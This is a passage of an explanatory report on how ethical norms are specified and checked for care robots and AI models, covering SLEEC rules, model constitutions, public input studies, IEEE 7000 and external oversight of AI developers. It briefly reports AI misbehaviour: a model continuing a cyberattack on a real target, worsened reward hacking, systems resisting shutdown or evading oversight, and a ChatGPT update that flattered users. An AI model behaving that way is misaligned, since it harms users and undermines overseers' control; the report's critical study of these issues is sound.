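- *Over-restrictiveness.* The rules prevent the robot from doing something it is there to do.
- *Redundancy.* A rule adds nothing to the others.

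Feng and colleagues reported 62 such problems in nine case studies with 233 rules. The rules covered robots in care and manufacturing, and drones that detect diseased trees. This suggests that even careful teams make mistakes in their rules, although the 62 problems include redundant rules, which may do no harm.

For ALMI, the tool also found that the fall rule was over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the rule forbade the robot from calling for help when the person needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to apply only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

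The same mistake is easy to repeat. When Calinescu and colleagues describe in plain English how the robot would enforce the corrected rule, they write that it blocks the call unless the person assents, and omit the condition about responsiveness. A programmer working from that sentence would reintroduce the error.

To fix the conflict with the fire rule, Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute. But a resident's refusal then counts for only a minute after any fall, even when there is no fire. The two rules can also still conflict if the robot is slow to call. For example, if a resident falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot has not yet called, the deadline for the call passes 30 seconds into the ban. It would be simpler to let the fire rule override the resident's refusal, since a fire endangers everybody in the building. Calinescu and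 colleagues do give the smoke alarm this priority when they describe how the robot runs.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the work differently. In its example, a humanoid robot for diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre has nine SLEEC rules that limit its behaviour while it runs. The robot's main program, rather than these rules, handles severe physical problems. This seems wise because a badly worded rule about consent is then less likely to delay an ambulance.

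A consistent set of rules can still be bad. A robot could follow "never knock" and "never apologise" without contradiction. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to run SLEEC rules with standard logic software, but warns that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

### Changing the norms later

The home's norms will change as residents come and go, as the law develops and as people get used to the robot. The First Edition described four ways for a system to update its norms. The system can compare people's behaviour with what its current norms predict, ask for guidance when it is very uncertain, accept instruction from members of the community, and respond to complaints when it has broken a norm.

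Learning from behaviour is the riskiest of these, because if staff stop knocking, the robot could learn to stop too. IEEE therefore wanted the system or its designer to consult users and community representatives before adding or changing a norm. In a nursing home, a log that residents can read might be enough for a small change, such as how loudly the robot speaks. The robot could propose larger changes for a panel to decide, and any change to when it reports a fall should go to the panel.

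An update can also cause trouble if it arrives at the wrong moment. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example from patient monitoring. A patient changes their consent setting while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. The new setting forbids the tracking, but stopping would violate the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. The researchers found this conflict by checking the update rules together with the ordinary ones. The team has to decide in advance whether the patient's refusal or the monitoring goal takes priority. If the patient is in no immediate danger, it seems the refusal should.

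Calinescu and colleagues regard updating a robot's rules as an unsolved problem. If the robot changes them while it is running, its designers' earlier checks may no longer apply. The robot also has to deal with very different time scales. A resident's consent may last for weeks, but the robot makes decisions several times a second, and it has to ask again when necessary without pestering her.

### Written norms for trained models

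Designers can't write a separate rule for everything a robot might say to a lonely resident, so they are likely to use a trained language model for conversation. The model's developer may have described its intended behaviour in a long document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec.

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company replaced it partly because Claude struggled to apply the company's guidelines to new situations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new version, published in January 2026, as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The new version explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them, but still contains some absolute rules, such as a ban on helping to make biological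 weapons.

This differs from the approach of IEEE's committee, which preferred norms because engineers could not build a value directly into a program. A language model, however, can learn from a discussion of honesty without anyone knowing where the model represents honesty.

The document affects the model mainly through training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. In outline, such a process can work like this:

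1. A model writes example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document describes, and the developer trains the new model on them.
2. The new model writes several answers to the same request.
3. A model that has the document ranks the answers by how well they fit it.
4. Further training makes answers like the highest-ranked ones more likely.

Suppose a resident asks the robot not to tell her daughter about a fall. The robot could promise to tell nobody, or it could say that the nurse needs to know but the resident can decide whether to tell her daughter. If raters rank the second answer higher in many similar cases, the model may learn to distinguish medical need from family curiosity without a written rule.

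There is good evidence that these documents affect the model. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training.

A model that can recite a document doesn't necessarily follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". In the company's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that its target was real. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, synthetic documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but made its later behaviour worse.

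A long document is also harder to check than a short rule. According to Willison, the new constitution is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. A nurse can read the curtain rule in a minute and predict what the robot will do, but she can't do that with the constitution. If the robot says something hurtful, nobody can reliably trace the remark to a particular passage.

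OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that combines background values with explicit rules and a process for changing them. OpenAI uses it in training, testing and governance, and publishes it so that outsiders can criticise it. Readers can then tell whether a bad answer reflects a model's failure to follow the Spec or a problem with the Spec itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported preliminary results from the company's own tests, in which models followed the Spec much better than its best system of the previous May but still had considerable room for improvement.

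One objection to both documents is that a general model has no single community whose norms it could adopt. A nursing home resident and a teenager in another country may use the same model. The companies partly accept this objection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and OpenAI thinks no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone.

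The developer can set the robot's general defaults and absolute limits, the nursing home can write instructions for its staff and residents, and each resident can choose how the robot should address her. SLEEC rules could then be used to check physical actions before the robot takes them. This combination is probably the most practical available, but a check on whether the robot may open the curtains wouldn't detect a patronising tone, which would still depend mostly on the robot's training.

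### Asking the public

Two developers have asked the public to help choose the default behaviour of AI systems. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. The resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on it showed less bias than a comparison model in nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. But because all the participants were American, a system trained on their principles would still follow American preferences when used in other countries.

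OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that recruited more widely, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

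The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80 percent figure may overstate how closely the Spec matched people's views. OpenAI noted that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have agreed with people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec. All participants had to read English, and OpenAI had chosen the requests. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

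OpenAI also kept the final decision, and was less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. One reason is that a participant judging one political answer doesn't have to think about the effect of a million similar answers on an election. But the public therefore had the least influence over the most important rules.

In January 2026, OpenAI published the reasons behind the participants' rankings. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had asked the participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and to add their own. After cleaning, the full collection contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflicted. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

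The shorter version can leave out minority views. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a criterion that the answer should explain the relevant Islamic context. The short list omits that criterion but keeps those on neutral tone and the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

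The full version's scoring gives individuals more weight. Each criterion an answer meets adds to its score the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it adds 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10. This keeps an unusual view from being outweighed, but it also allows one determined person to count as much as 16 people with moderate views.

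Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. When participants compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, getting about 75 percent of the pairs right. The group result may matter most to a company that sets one default for millions of people, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a resident who has to live with the robot in her own room.

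### Checking for compatible norms

Once designers have built norms into a robot, they need a standard to test it against. In its 2016 draft, IEEE preferred norms that are compatible with human ones to norms that are identical, because people expect different things of machines than of one another. Its examples were that people may not apply norms about expressing emotion to a machine that has none, and may expect a machine to destroy itself if that would save a person from harm.

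A few situations in a nursing home show the difference.

| Situation | What residents may expect of a carer | What they may expect of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A resident is crying. | Offer sympathy, perhaps from similar experience. | Offer comfort and call someone, without claiming to have felt grief. |
| The night shift is long. | Take breaks. | Work without regular breaks. |
| The door is closed. | Knock and wait. | Knock and wait, and make clear whether its camera is on. |

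The third row matters because "compatible" must not become an excuse for lower standards. The robot has to respect all the reasons people value a closed door, and it has an extra duty because it carries a camera.

The committee's advice suggests a way to test compatibility, although it gives no formula. Researchers could show residents and staff a set of situations and ask separately what a carer should do and what the robot should do. They would then compare the robot's behaviour in those situations with the answers about the robot. A robot that never takes a break would pass this test, but it would fail one that required it to follow the same norms as a human carer.

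IEEE also wanted evaluators to measure how much people approve of and trust the system, how well it adapts to them and whether they benefit from it. It wanted evaluators to start in a safe test area before release and continue for as long as the system is in use.

Trust is the easiest of these measures to misread. The 2016 draft cited research in which people in an emergency evacuation trusted a robot too much. If residents trust the robot completely but it misses one fall in ten, a high trust score shows that they trust it too much. Evaluators should compare people's trust with the robot's record.

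Averages can also hide the people the identification step was meant to protect. If 36 of 40 residents approve of the robot, the approval rate is 90 percent, even if the other four are the only wheelchair users. The First Edition recommended testing whether a system applies its norms differently to different groups, and noted that speech recognition had been less accurate for women than for men. A robot with that fault would mishear women's refusals more often, so the same consent rule would protect women less than men.

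For explicit rules, engineers can also check the design mathematically. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of ALMI that could finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A checking tool compared this design with the fall rule and produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when someone fell. It took five minutes to call for help, one more than the rule allowed. The engineers could find this fault before the robot was built, but the result depends on how accurately the design models the real machine. A robot whose camera misses the fall won't call for help, even if its design passes the check.

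### How well models judge norms across cultures

Researchers have no such proof for language models, so they have to rely on tests. In *NormAd* (2025), Rao and colleagues compiled about 2,600 short descriptions of everyday etiquette in 75 countries and asked models whether the behaviour was socially acceptable. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant norm, the best models were right less than 82 percent of the time, compared with over 95 percent for people. When the models were given only the country and a general value, their accuracy fell below 60 percent. They also did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the Global South.

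The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how 2026 models would score. More usefully, the test showed that the models judged much better when someone told them the norm. This supports IEEE's advice to find out the norms first instead of trusting a system to infer them from broad values.

A higher score would not show that a model is ready for a nursing home either. The test measures how a model judges a written story, and a model that knows visitors should take off their shoes may still say something rude to a visitor. The test also treats each country as one community. A home in Birmingham may have residents who grew up in Jamaica, Poland and Punjab. Even two women from the same village may disagree about whether a male-voiced robot should help them wash, so the robot's designers would have to ask them both.

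## Turning values into requirements with IEEE 7000

Suppose the robot's designers do ask both women. One says she wants to keep her dignity, and the other says she doesn't want to feel watched. These answers are useful, but they are too abstract for an engineer to build from. IEEE 7000, a standard that IEEE approved in June 2021, sets out a process for turning answers like these into requirements that a team can build and check.

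The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard is voluntary and covers any kind of product, with or without AI. IEEE (2021) lists it as active, with no revision project, and offers the text for free. Sarah Spiekermann, who studies information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the working group and the main author of its first drafts. She calls the method *value-based engineering* and has co-written much of the research on how well it works.

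IEEE's committee on norms started from norms because people can observe them more easily than values. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, agree but start from values because a norm can serve bad ends. For example, politicians could make total transparency a norm to monitor citizens. A team should therefore ask which value a norm serves before building it in.

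### Five linked processes

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) divides the work into five processes, each with its own tasks, inputs and outputs. In simplified form, they fit together like this:

| Process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | A rough idea for a product | A description of how the system will work, whom it will affect, where data will flow and which parts other companies control |
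| Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | That description, and what stakeholders say about it | A ranked set of values |
| Ethical requirements definition | The ranked values, with relevant law and philosophy | Requirements, each linked to a value |
| Ethical risk-based design | The requirements | Features and policies that protect each requirement from whatever threatens it |
| Transparency management | Decisions from the other four processes | A record of what the team decided, why, and who agreed |

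Each process uses the output of the one before, so an early omission carries through to the end. If nobody lists the night staff among the people the care robot will affect, nobody will ask what they value, and no requirement will protect those values.

A *Value Lead*, who needs to know moral philosophy and understand engineering, guides the team through the work. But Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) stress in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", since managers and developers have to share the responsibility.

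The team records its decisions in a *Value Register*. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that executives sign for the priorities they choose and engineers for the risks they accept. They mention Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build software that misreported the cars' emissions. They think that if nobody wants to sign for a decision, the team should reconsider it.

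### Asking what people value

The standard takes its main questions from three theories in moral philosophy. *Utilitarianism* judges actions by their consequences for everybody's wellbeing, *virtue ethics* is about good character, and *duty ethics*, in Immanuel Kant's version, asks which principles a person could want everyone to follow. Teams put one question from each theory to stakeholders:

- *Utilitarianism.* If the system were in wide use, which human, social, economic or other values would it affect, for better or worse?
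- *Virtue ethics.* What would it do to people's character in the long run?
- *Duty ethics.* Which of the affected values are so important that you would want society to preserve them?

Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the team can add a fourth question based on it.

A team that uses ethical theories only as prompts doesn't have to decide which one is right, but their differences matter when the team ranks the answers. Suppose a camera in the dining room would slightly reassure 39 residents and humiliate one. A utilitarian would weigh the total benefit against the harm, while a follower of Kant would ask whether the home was using that resident merely as a means. The standard's seven ranking criteria lean towards Kant. One forbids using people merely as a means, and another requires leaders to accept responsibility for the priorities according to their own principles.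 The remaining criteria concern the good of society, the environment, the organisation's mission and principles, and existing ethical guidelines.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that value-based engineering does not treat values as trade-offs. That seems too optimistic, because whenever two values compete for the same budget or screen space, their ranking determines what to sacrifice.

They also want teams to begin without a ready-made list of values. Most published lists for AI contain much the same values, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, which don't help with every choice. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. Yandex's Russian assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event." Choosing between these answers means choosing between compassion and toughness, neither of which is on the usual lists.

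A list can also narrow what people notice. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the most important issue. Another group, which hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness mattered most. The groups differed in two ways, so their different answers may be due to the visit rather than the list.

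The second group also reported that older customers cared less about privacy once they got help in return. A company that wants their data might welcome this finding, so in the ranking step the team has to compare its priorities with law and human rights agreements. In the shop, this could move privacy back above helpfulness. The team therefore still uses the familiar lists, but only after people have had a chance to raise things that are not on them.

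### From a value to a requirement

The standard distinguishes values from the qualities that support or undermine them. Privacy is a *core value*, meaning one that is central in this setting. Informed consent is a *value quality*, a more concrete condition that supports privacy, while secret recording is a quality that undermines it. An *ethical value requirement* states what the organisation or system must do about a quality. Engineers then build features that make the value possible. For example, they can put a large green button for summoning staff in the shop's app, but they can't build in helpfulness itself, because that also depends on whether staff come.

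Stakeholders seldom name all the qualities that matter, so the Value Lead adds the missing ones from law and philosophy. In the telemedicine study described below, participants associated privacy with anonymity, data security and control over health records. European data protection law supplied others, such as a patient's right to take their data elsewhere.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) give the example of a requirement that users can consent to data processing "in an easy and informed way". They define "informed" to mean that the information is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand it. The team can then add a threshold, for instance that nine in ten new patients can say afterwards who will see their data. The team also needs to test enough patients. If 18 of 20 pass, the observed rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent lower bound on the true rate is only about 72 percent.

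Each requirement then takes one of three routes:

- Managers can meet it directly, for example by hiring enough staff to answer the green button.
- In the ordinary design route, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, and add a safeguard against each threat.
- If life, health or another critical value is at stake, the team also assesses how much damage each threat could do and how likely it is, and records the risk that remains.

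Every item has a number in the Value Register, so an engineer who wonders why a feature exists can trace it back to a requirement, a quality and a core value. A manager can also start from a value, such as dignity, and see whether anyone has built anything for it.

### A telemedicine service from value to check

The best-documented case is *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, in which Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019) applied a draft of the standard to an Austrian start-up's plan. The start-up, which they call TM, intended to let patients talk to a doctor by video. The doctor would make a first diagnosis, write prescriptions and sick notes, and refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had recommended.

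They began by imagining that the company had succeeded. They assumed that TM would supply 30 to 40 percent of the business of the specialists it recommended, and that more than 10 percent of its patients would not speak German well enough for a consultation. At that size, TM could make or ruin a doctor's practice through its recommendations. Nobody would notice this effect in a trial with 50 patients. They also checked how much control the company would have over its suppliers. It could audit the firm that hosted its data, but the available video services offered only standard contracts.

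Eighteen pairs of students then answered the moral questions, imagining themselves as patients, doctors, insurers and others. The company's business plan mentioned 12 values. The researchers found 93 in the students' answers and grouped them around 14 core values, including trust, equality, privacy and patience.

The ranking changed what kind of company TM would be. The chief executive moved pictures of the groups around on a table while he and the researchers discussed what each arrangement would mean. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made TM a service where doctors helped one another with difficult cases. He put equality first because he wanted everyone to have access to a good specialist. Privacy then moved above trust in his list because of data protection law.

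Two requirements for equality illustrate the method's next steps. The harms and changes come from the published work on TM, which reports no checks of a finished design, so the last row only suggests checks a team could do.

| | Equal care | Access to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| What would harm it | A doctor who sees that a patient is uninsured may take less care. | The specialist may turn the patient away or charge more than they can pay. |
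| Requirement | Doctors give patients the same care whatever their insurance. | Every patient can see a recommended specialist at an affordable price. |
| Change | The doctor's screen does not show the patient's insurance status. | The company recruits specialists who agree to treat poor patients affordably. |
| Possible check | Compare the care that insured and uninsured patients with similar complaints receive. | Count how many uninsured patients get an appointment within a month. |

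The two changes can work against each other. A doctor who can't see that a patient is uninsured may refer them to a specialist they can't afford. The software could solve this by offering only specialists who will accept the patient, without telling the doctor why the others are missing. A team that traced the requirements without comparing them could miss this conflict, even with a perfect register.

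#### What became of the warning

The students had also seen that ranking doctors could lead to envy, competition and dishonest recommendations. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) reported that the chief executive did not want to hear this. He had already spent a year on the project when the students briefed him, and he spent another in talks with doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate. He then gave up the idea of ranking doctors.

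This is fairly good evidence that the method can find a real problem. The 2019 study already contained the warning, and it was one reason the team recommended a different strategy, so it was not just a lucky guess in a long list. In IEEE's terms, the team identified the behaviour, but the chief executive did not pre-empt it. However, the only account comes from the people who gave the warning, and nobody knows whether the strategy they recommended would have succeeded.

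The draft procedure had a related weakness. When the researchers wrote requirements, they left out any value quality that the company could not influence. Leaving these out makes sense for a list of things to build, but a company should know about threats it can't influence before it invests.

### Compared with a hazard analysis

Much of the IEEE 7000 process resembles STPA, the hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands. In both methods, analysts start from what stakeholders care about and turn each concern into a constraint on the design.

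Value-based engineering differs from hazard analysis mainly in that it also looks for goods to promote. An STPA of the telemedicine service would treat privacy as something the service might damage. The students noticed that the service could also increase privacy, because someone who is afraid of having HIV could talk to a doctor anonymously. A hazard analysis of the shop's tracking system might produce strict limits on who can see a customer's location, but probably not a help button.

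Asking about virtue also reveals harms to character, which people rarely report. People who get used to seeing a doctor through an app at any hour may become less patient, and then angry when they have to wait. Analysts using STPA could list this as a loss, but someone would have to ask about it first.

Hazard analysis is better at examining how the system works, because analysts ask the same questions about every command. People who are asked about values have no such list of questions, and few residents would think of a message that arrives after the robot has opened the door. It therefore makes sense for a nursing home to use both methods. Talking to residents would establish the requirement that the robot waits for an answer before entering. Analysts could then use STPA to find out how the robot might enter anyway, perhaps because it mistakes a voice on the television for permission.

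### Whether it improves on ordinary practice

Giving engineers a code of conduct takes less work than a process like IEEE 7000, but there is evidence that it does little to make them think about ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. This had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. The experiment used hypothetical cases, so it can't show how a code affects a working team over several years. It also doesn't show that a longer process works better.

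*The Power of Ethics* (2023) is the most direct test of the moral questions. Bednar and Spiekermann compared them with *product roadmapping*, in which a company plans features from its customers' needs, its competitors and the technology it expects to have. Participants planned a food-delivery app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. The moral questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values as roadmapping did, and those ideas were more original and covered more kinds of value. With the moral questions, participants also thought of possible harms to a wider range of people.

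People asked about values should produce more ideas about values than people asked about features, so part of the threefold difference is unsurprising. A stricter comparison group would simply be told to list whom the product might help or harm, which would show whether the moral theory adds anything. As with the early research on premortems, more ideas are not necessarily better ones. But a broad list is still useful to a team that might otherwise never think about the people who don't use its product.

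Counts of values also depend heavily on who counts them. The 2019 study of TM reported 93 distinct values. The 2020 paper reported 214 possible negative effects on values and 253 positive ones. The 2022 article, apparently about the same company, reported 54 distinct violations and 63 values promoted. These figures may all be correct, because the researchers grouped the answers differently, but the variation is a reason not to treat any of them as a measure of success. In the 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler claim that the method finds ten times as many value harms as ordinary development. That figure comes from three case studies by Spiekermann and Bednar and needs confirmation from researchers who did not help create the method.

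None of these results shows that products built this way made people better off. Spiekermann and Winkler doubted in 2020 that anyone could prove such a benefit with numbers, since one user may value a privacy setting that another never notices. They recommended collecting people's experiences instead. Interviews would help, but some outcomes are easy to count, such as how many uninsured patients saw a specialist.

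### The cost and the guest list

The method takes time. Sorting the answers about TM took several days, before anyone had written a requirement. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a platform run by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that value-based engineering would change how one designs a system by 80 to 85 percent, and said he would "definitely use it again". He was speaking in an interview with Spiekermann, which may have made him a little more enthusiastic, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the amount of change.

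Supporters can reply that a bad idea costs more when a company discovers it late. TM is weak evidence for this, because the company had the analysis and still lost the year. It supports the narrower claim that a company should do the analysis before it fixes its business plan. In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler accept that managers are less willing to change a product's purpose later. They say a company can still apply the method to an existing product, but must be prepared to invest heavily and perhaps rebuild the system's architecture.

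The result also depends on who takes part. Only students answered the questions about TM, imagining the views of patients and specialists. They worried that patients would lie to get sick notes, and the researchers' list of people affected included students who might want one on exam days. An 80-year-old with a heart condition might have raised different concerns first.

To guard against this, the standard's supporters want teams to include people who never use the product but are affected by it, critics of the product, organisations that speak for minorities, and representatives from each region where the company will sell it. The legal analysis also fills some gaps, as it did for privacy. But no statute lists the qualities of patience or empathy, so for these values the team relies almost entirely on the people taking part.

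The Value Lead has a great deal of influence over what happens to participants' answers. In the TM study, the researchers identified core values by counting how often participants mentioned them, which favours common concerns. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledged that counting could hide something more essential, and advised experts to trust their own judgement and then check it with the participants. Without that check, one expert's idea of what people meant could replace what they said.

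### What a company can claim

IEEE 7000 does not set a minimum level of privacy, fairness or any other value. A company chooses its own priorities and thresholds, so two companies could both follow the process and build very different products. The researchers found three possible strategies for TM alone. In one, based on comfort, patients would turn to the company at any hour, and the researchers warned that some might become addicted to constant care.

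In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler proposed judging a company by its documented effort and measuring its "ethical maturity" by how many groups of core values it had addressed. By that measure, a company that addressed all 14 groups badly could look more mature than one that dealt properly with three.

A better defence is that a single level would make little sense for a teddy bear, a hospital and a shop. The law sets a minimum in each case, and outsiders can see from the register what the company has added, but only if the company shows it to them. An auditor can then ask why it chose 90 percent and whether it tested 20 patients or 2,000. According to the notices at the front of the text, IEEE standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety", and following one does not amount to obeying the law.

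IEEE runs a separate certification programme for AI systems, CertifAIEd, whose assessors use criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Buyers can compare certifications more easily than Value Registers, but the four criteria are the kind of ready-made list that value-based engineers try not to start from. A chatbot could meet these criteria and still answer a lonely resident coldly.

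### Models without a fixed use

Like a hazard analysis, the first process depends on knowing what the system is for. Experts on the working group objected that developers of general technology can't say what it will be used for, since the same image recognition software might look for tumours or guide a drone. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler replied that teams should start considering uses as early as possible, and at the latest when somebody trains or applies the technology for a particular industry. They cited Project Maven, in which Google's engineers were unpleasantly surprised that the company meant their image recognition work for military use.

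The latest point in that advice is often too late for a large language model, because another company has already made most of the decisions about how the model behaves by the time a clinic buys access. According to the 2022 article, the standard depends on suppliers giving access to their systems, and many do not. If no supplier is reliable enough, the organisation may have to build the component itself, which very few clinics could do with a language model.

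The model's developer can't describe every use, but it can still ask some of the questions. It has to decide how the model will normally answer "I am so sad" before knowing who will say it. The virtue question suits this decision particularly well because millions of people may get the same style of answer every day.

A trained model also makes the last step, from a requirement to the system's behaviour, less certain. TM's engineers could have removed insurance status from the doctor's screen and been certain it no longer appeared there. But the company also hoped to train a diagnosis tool on patients' data one day, and that tool might infer who was uninsured from their address or medical history, even if the training data had no insurance field. The register would still show a complete line from equality to the deleted field even if this happened, so the team would also have to test whether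 the tool treated uninsured patients differently.

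## Who reviews the design and who can stop it

Suppose the team tests the diagnosis tool a week before launch and finds that it does treat uninsured patients worse. Somebody has to decide whether to launch anyway, and the people who built the tool are badly placed to do so. In 2016, IEEE's safety committee warned that researchers may be too optimistic about the benefits and dangers of their own work, and it recommended review boards.

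### Review boards and triggers

IEEE wanted each board to consist of impartial experts with varied knowledge, and to work with researchers from the start of a project. A board that first sees a system just before release has few options, because by then the company has spent the money. The organisation would also decide in advance which events call for a special review. IEEE gave three examples:

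- the system performs dramatically better than expected;
- it rapidly improves itself;
- it resists correction or shutdown.

It helps to choose these triggers early, because a team whose model has just scored twice what it expected will want to celebrate rather than review the result. The first trigger also requires a written forecast. If a team writes down that it expects 40 percent on a test and will hold a review at 60, nobody can later claim that they expected about 75.

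IEEE's boards would "support and oversee" researchers, but the committee did not give the boards the power to stop a project. It also wanted researchers to be able to tell the wider field, without fear of retribution, if their laboratory was neglecting safety.

### Who checks AI developers in late 2026

The largest AI developers now have safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Many of the conditions are *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm. A model that reaches one usually needs stronger safeguards, and work stops only if the company can't provide them.

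Each company also has internal reviewers, listed in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

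In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data, and talk to staff, when an evaluation requires it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

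Apollo's terms with OpenAI appear in a post by thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So Apollo could publish an embarrassing conclusion but might have to leave out the evidence that would convince a sceptic. The terms cover access and publication but don't give Apollo authority to stop a training run.

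California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

| Check | What it involves | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The company adds safeguards or stops work when a model reaches a set level. | Mostly voluntary, but California can hold a company to its published framework. |
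| Internal review | Company committees advise on or approve releases. | The company sets the rules and can change them. |
| Outside evaluators | Specialists examine models and publish reports. | Only as far as their contracts go. The White House Accord, under which OpenAI agreed to such assessments, is voluntary. |
| California's law | Developers publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. | Yes. The attorney general can seek fines, but the law does not require an outside audit. |
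| The EU's AI Act | Developers evaluate models and reduce systemic risks. | Yes. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also calls for outside evaluation in many cases, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has the strongest power to stop a model, but that power applies to the European market and would be of little use against a training run in a San Francisco laboratory.

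California law can make a company's own promises legally binding. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying a statement in the model's safety report only clarified ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's decisions and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents makes the legal duties easier to find, but it may also make promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce.

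### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though people at the company sensed something was wrong with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

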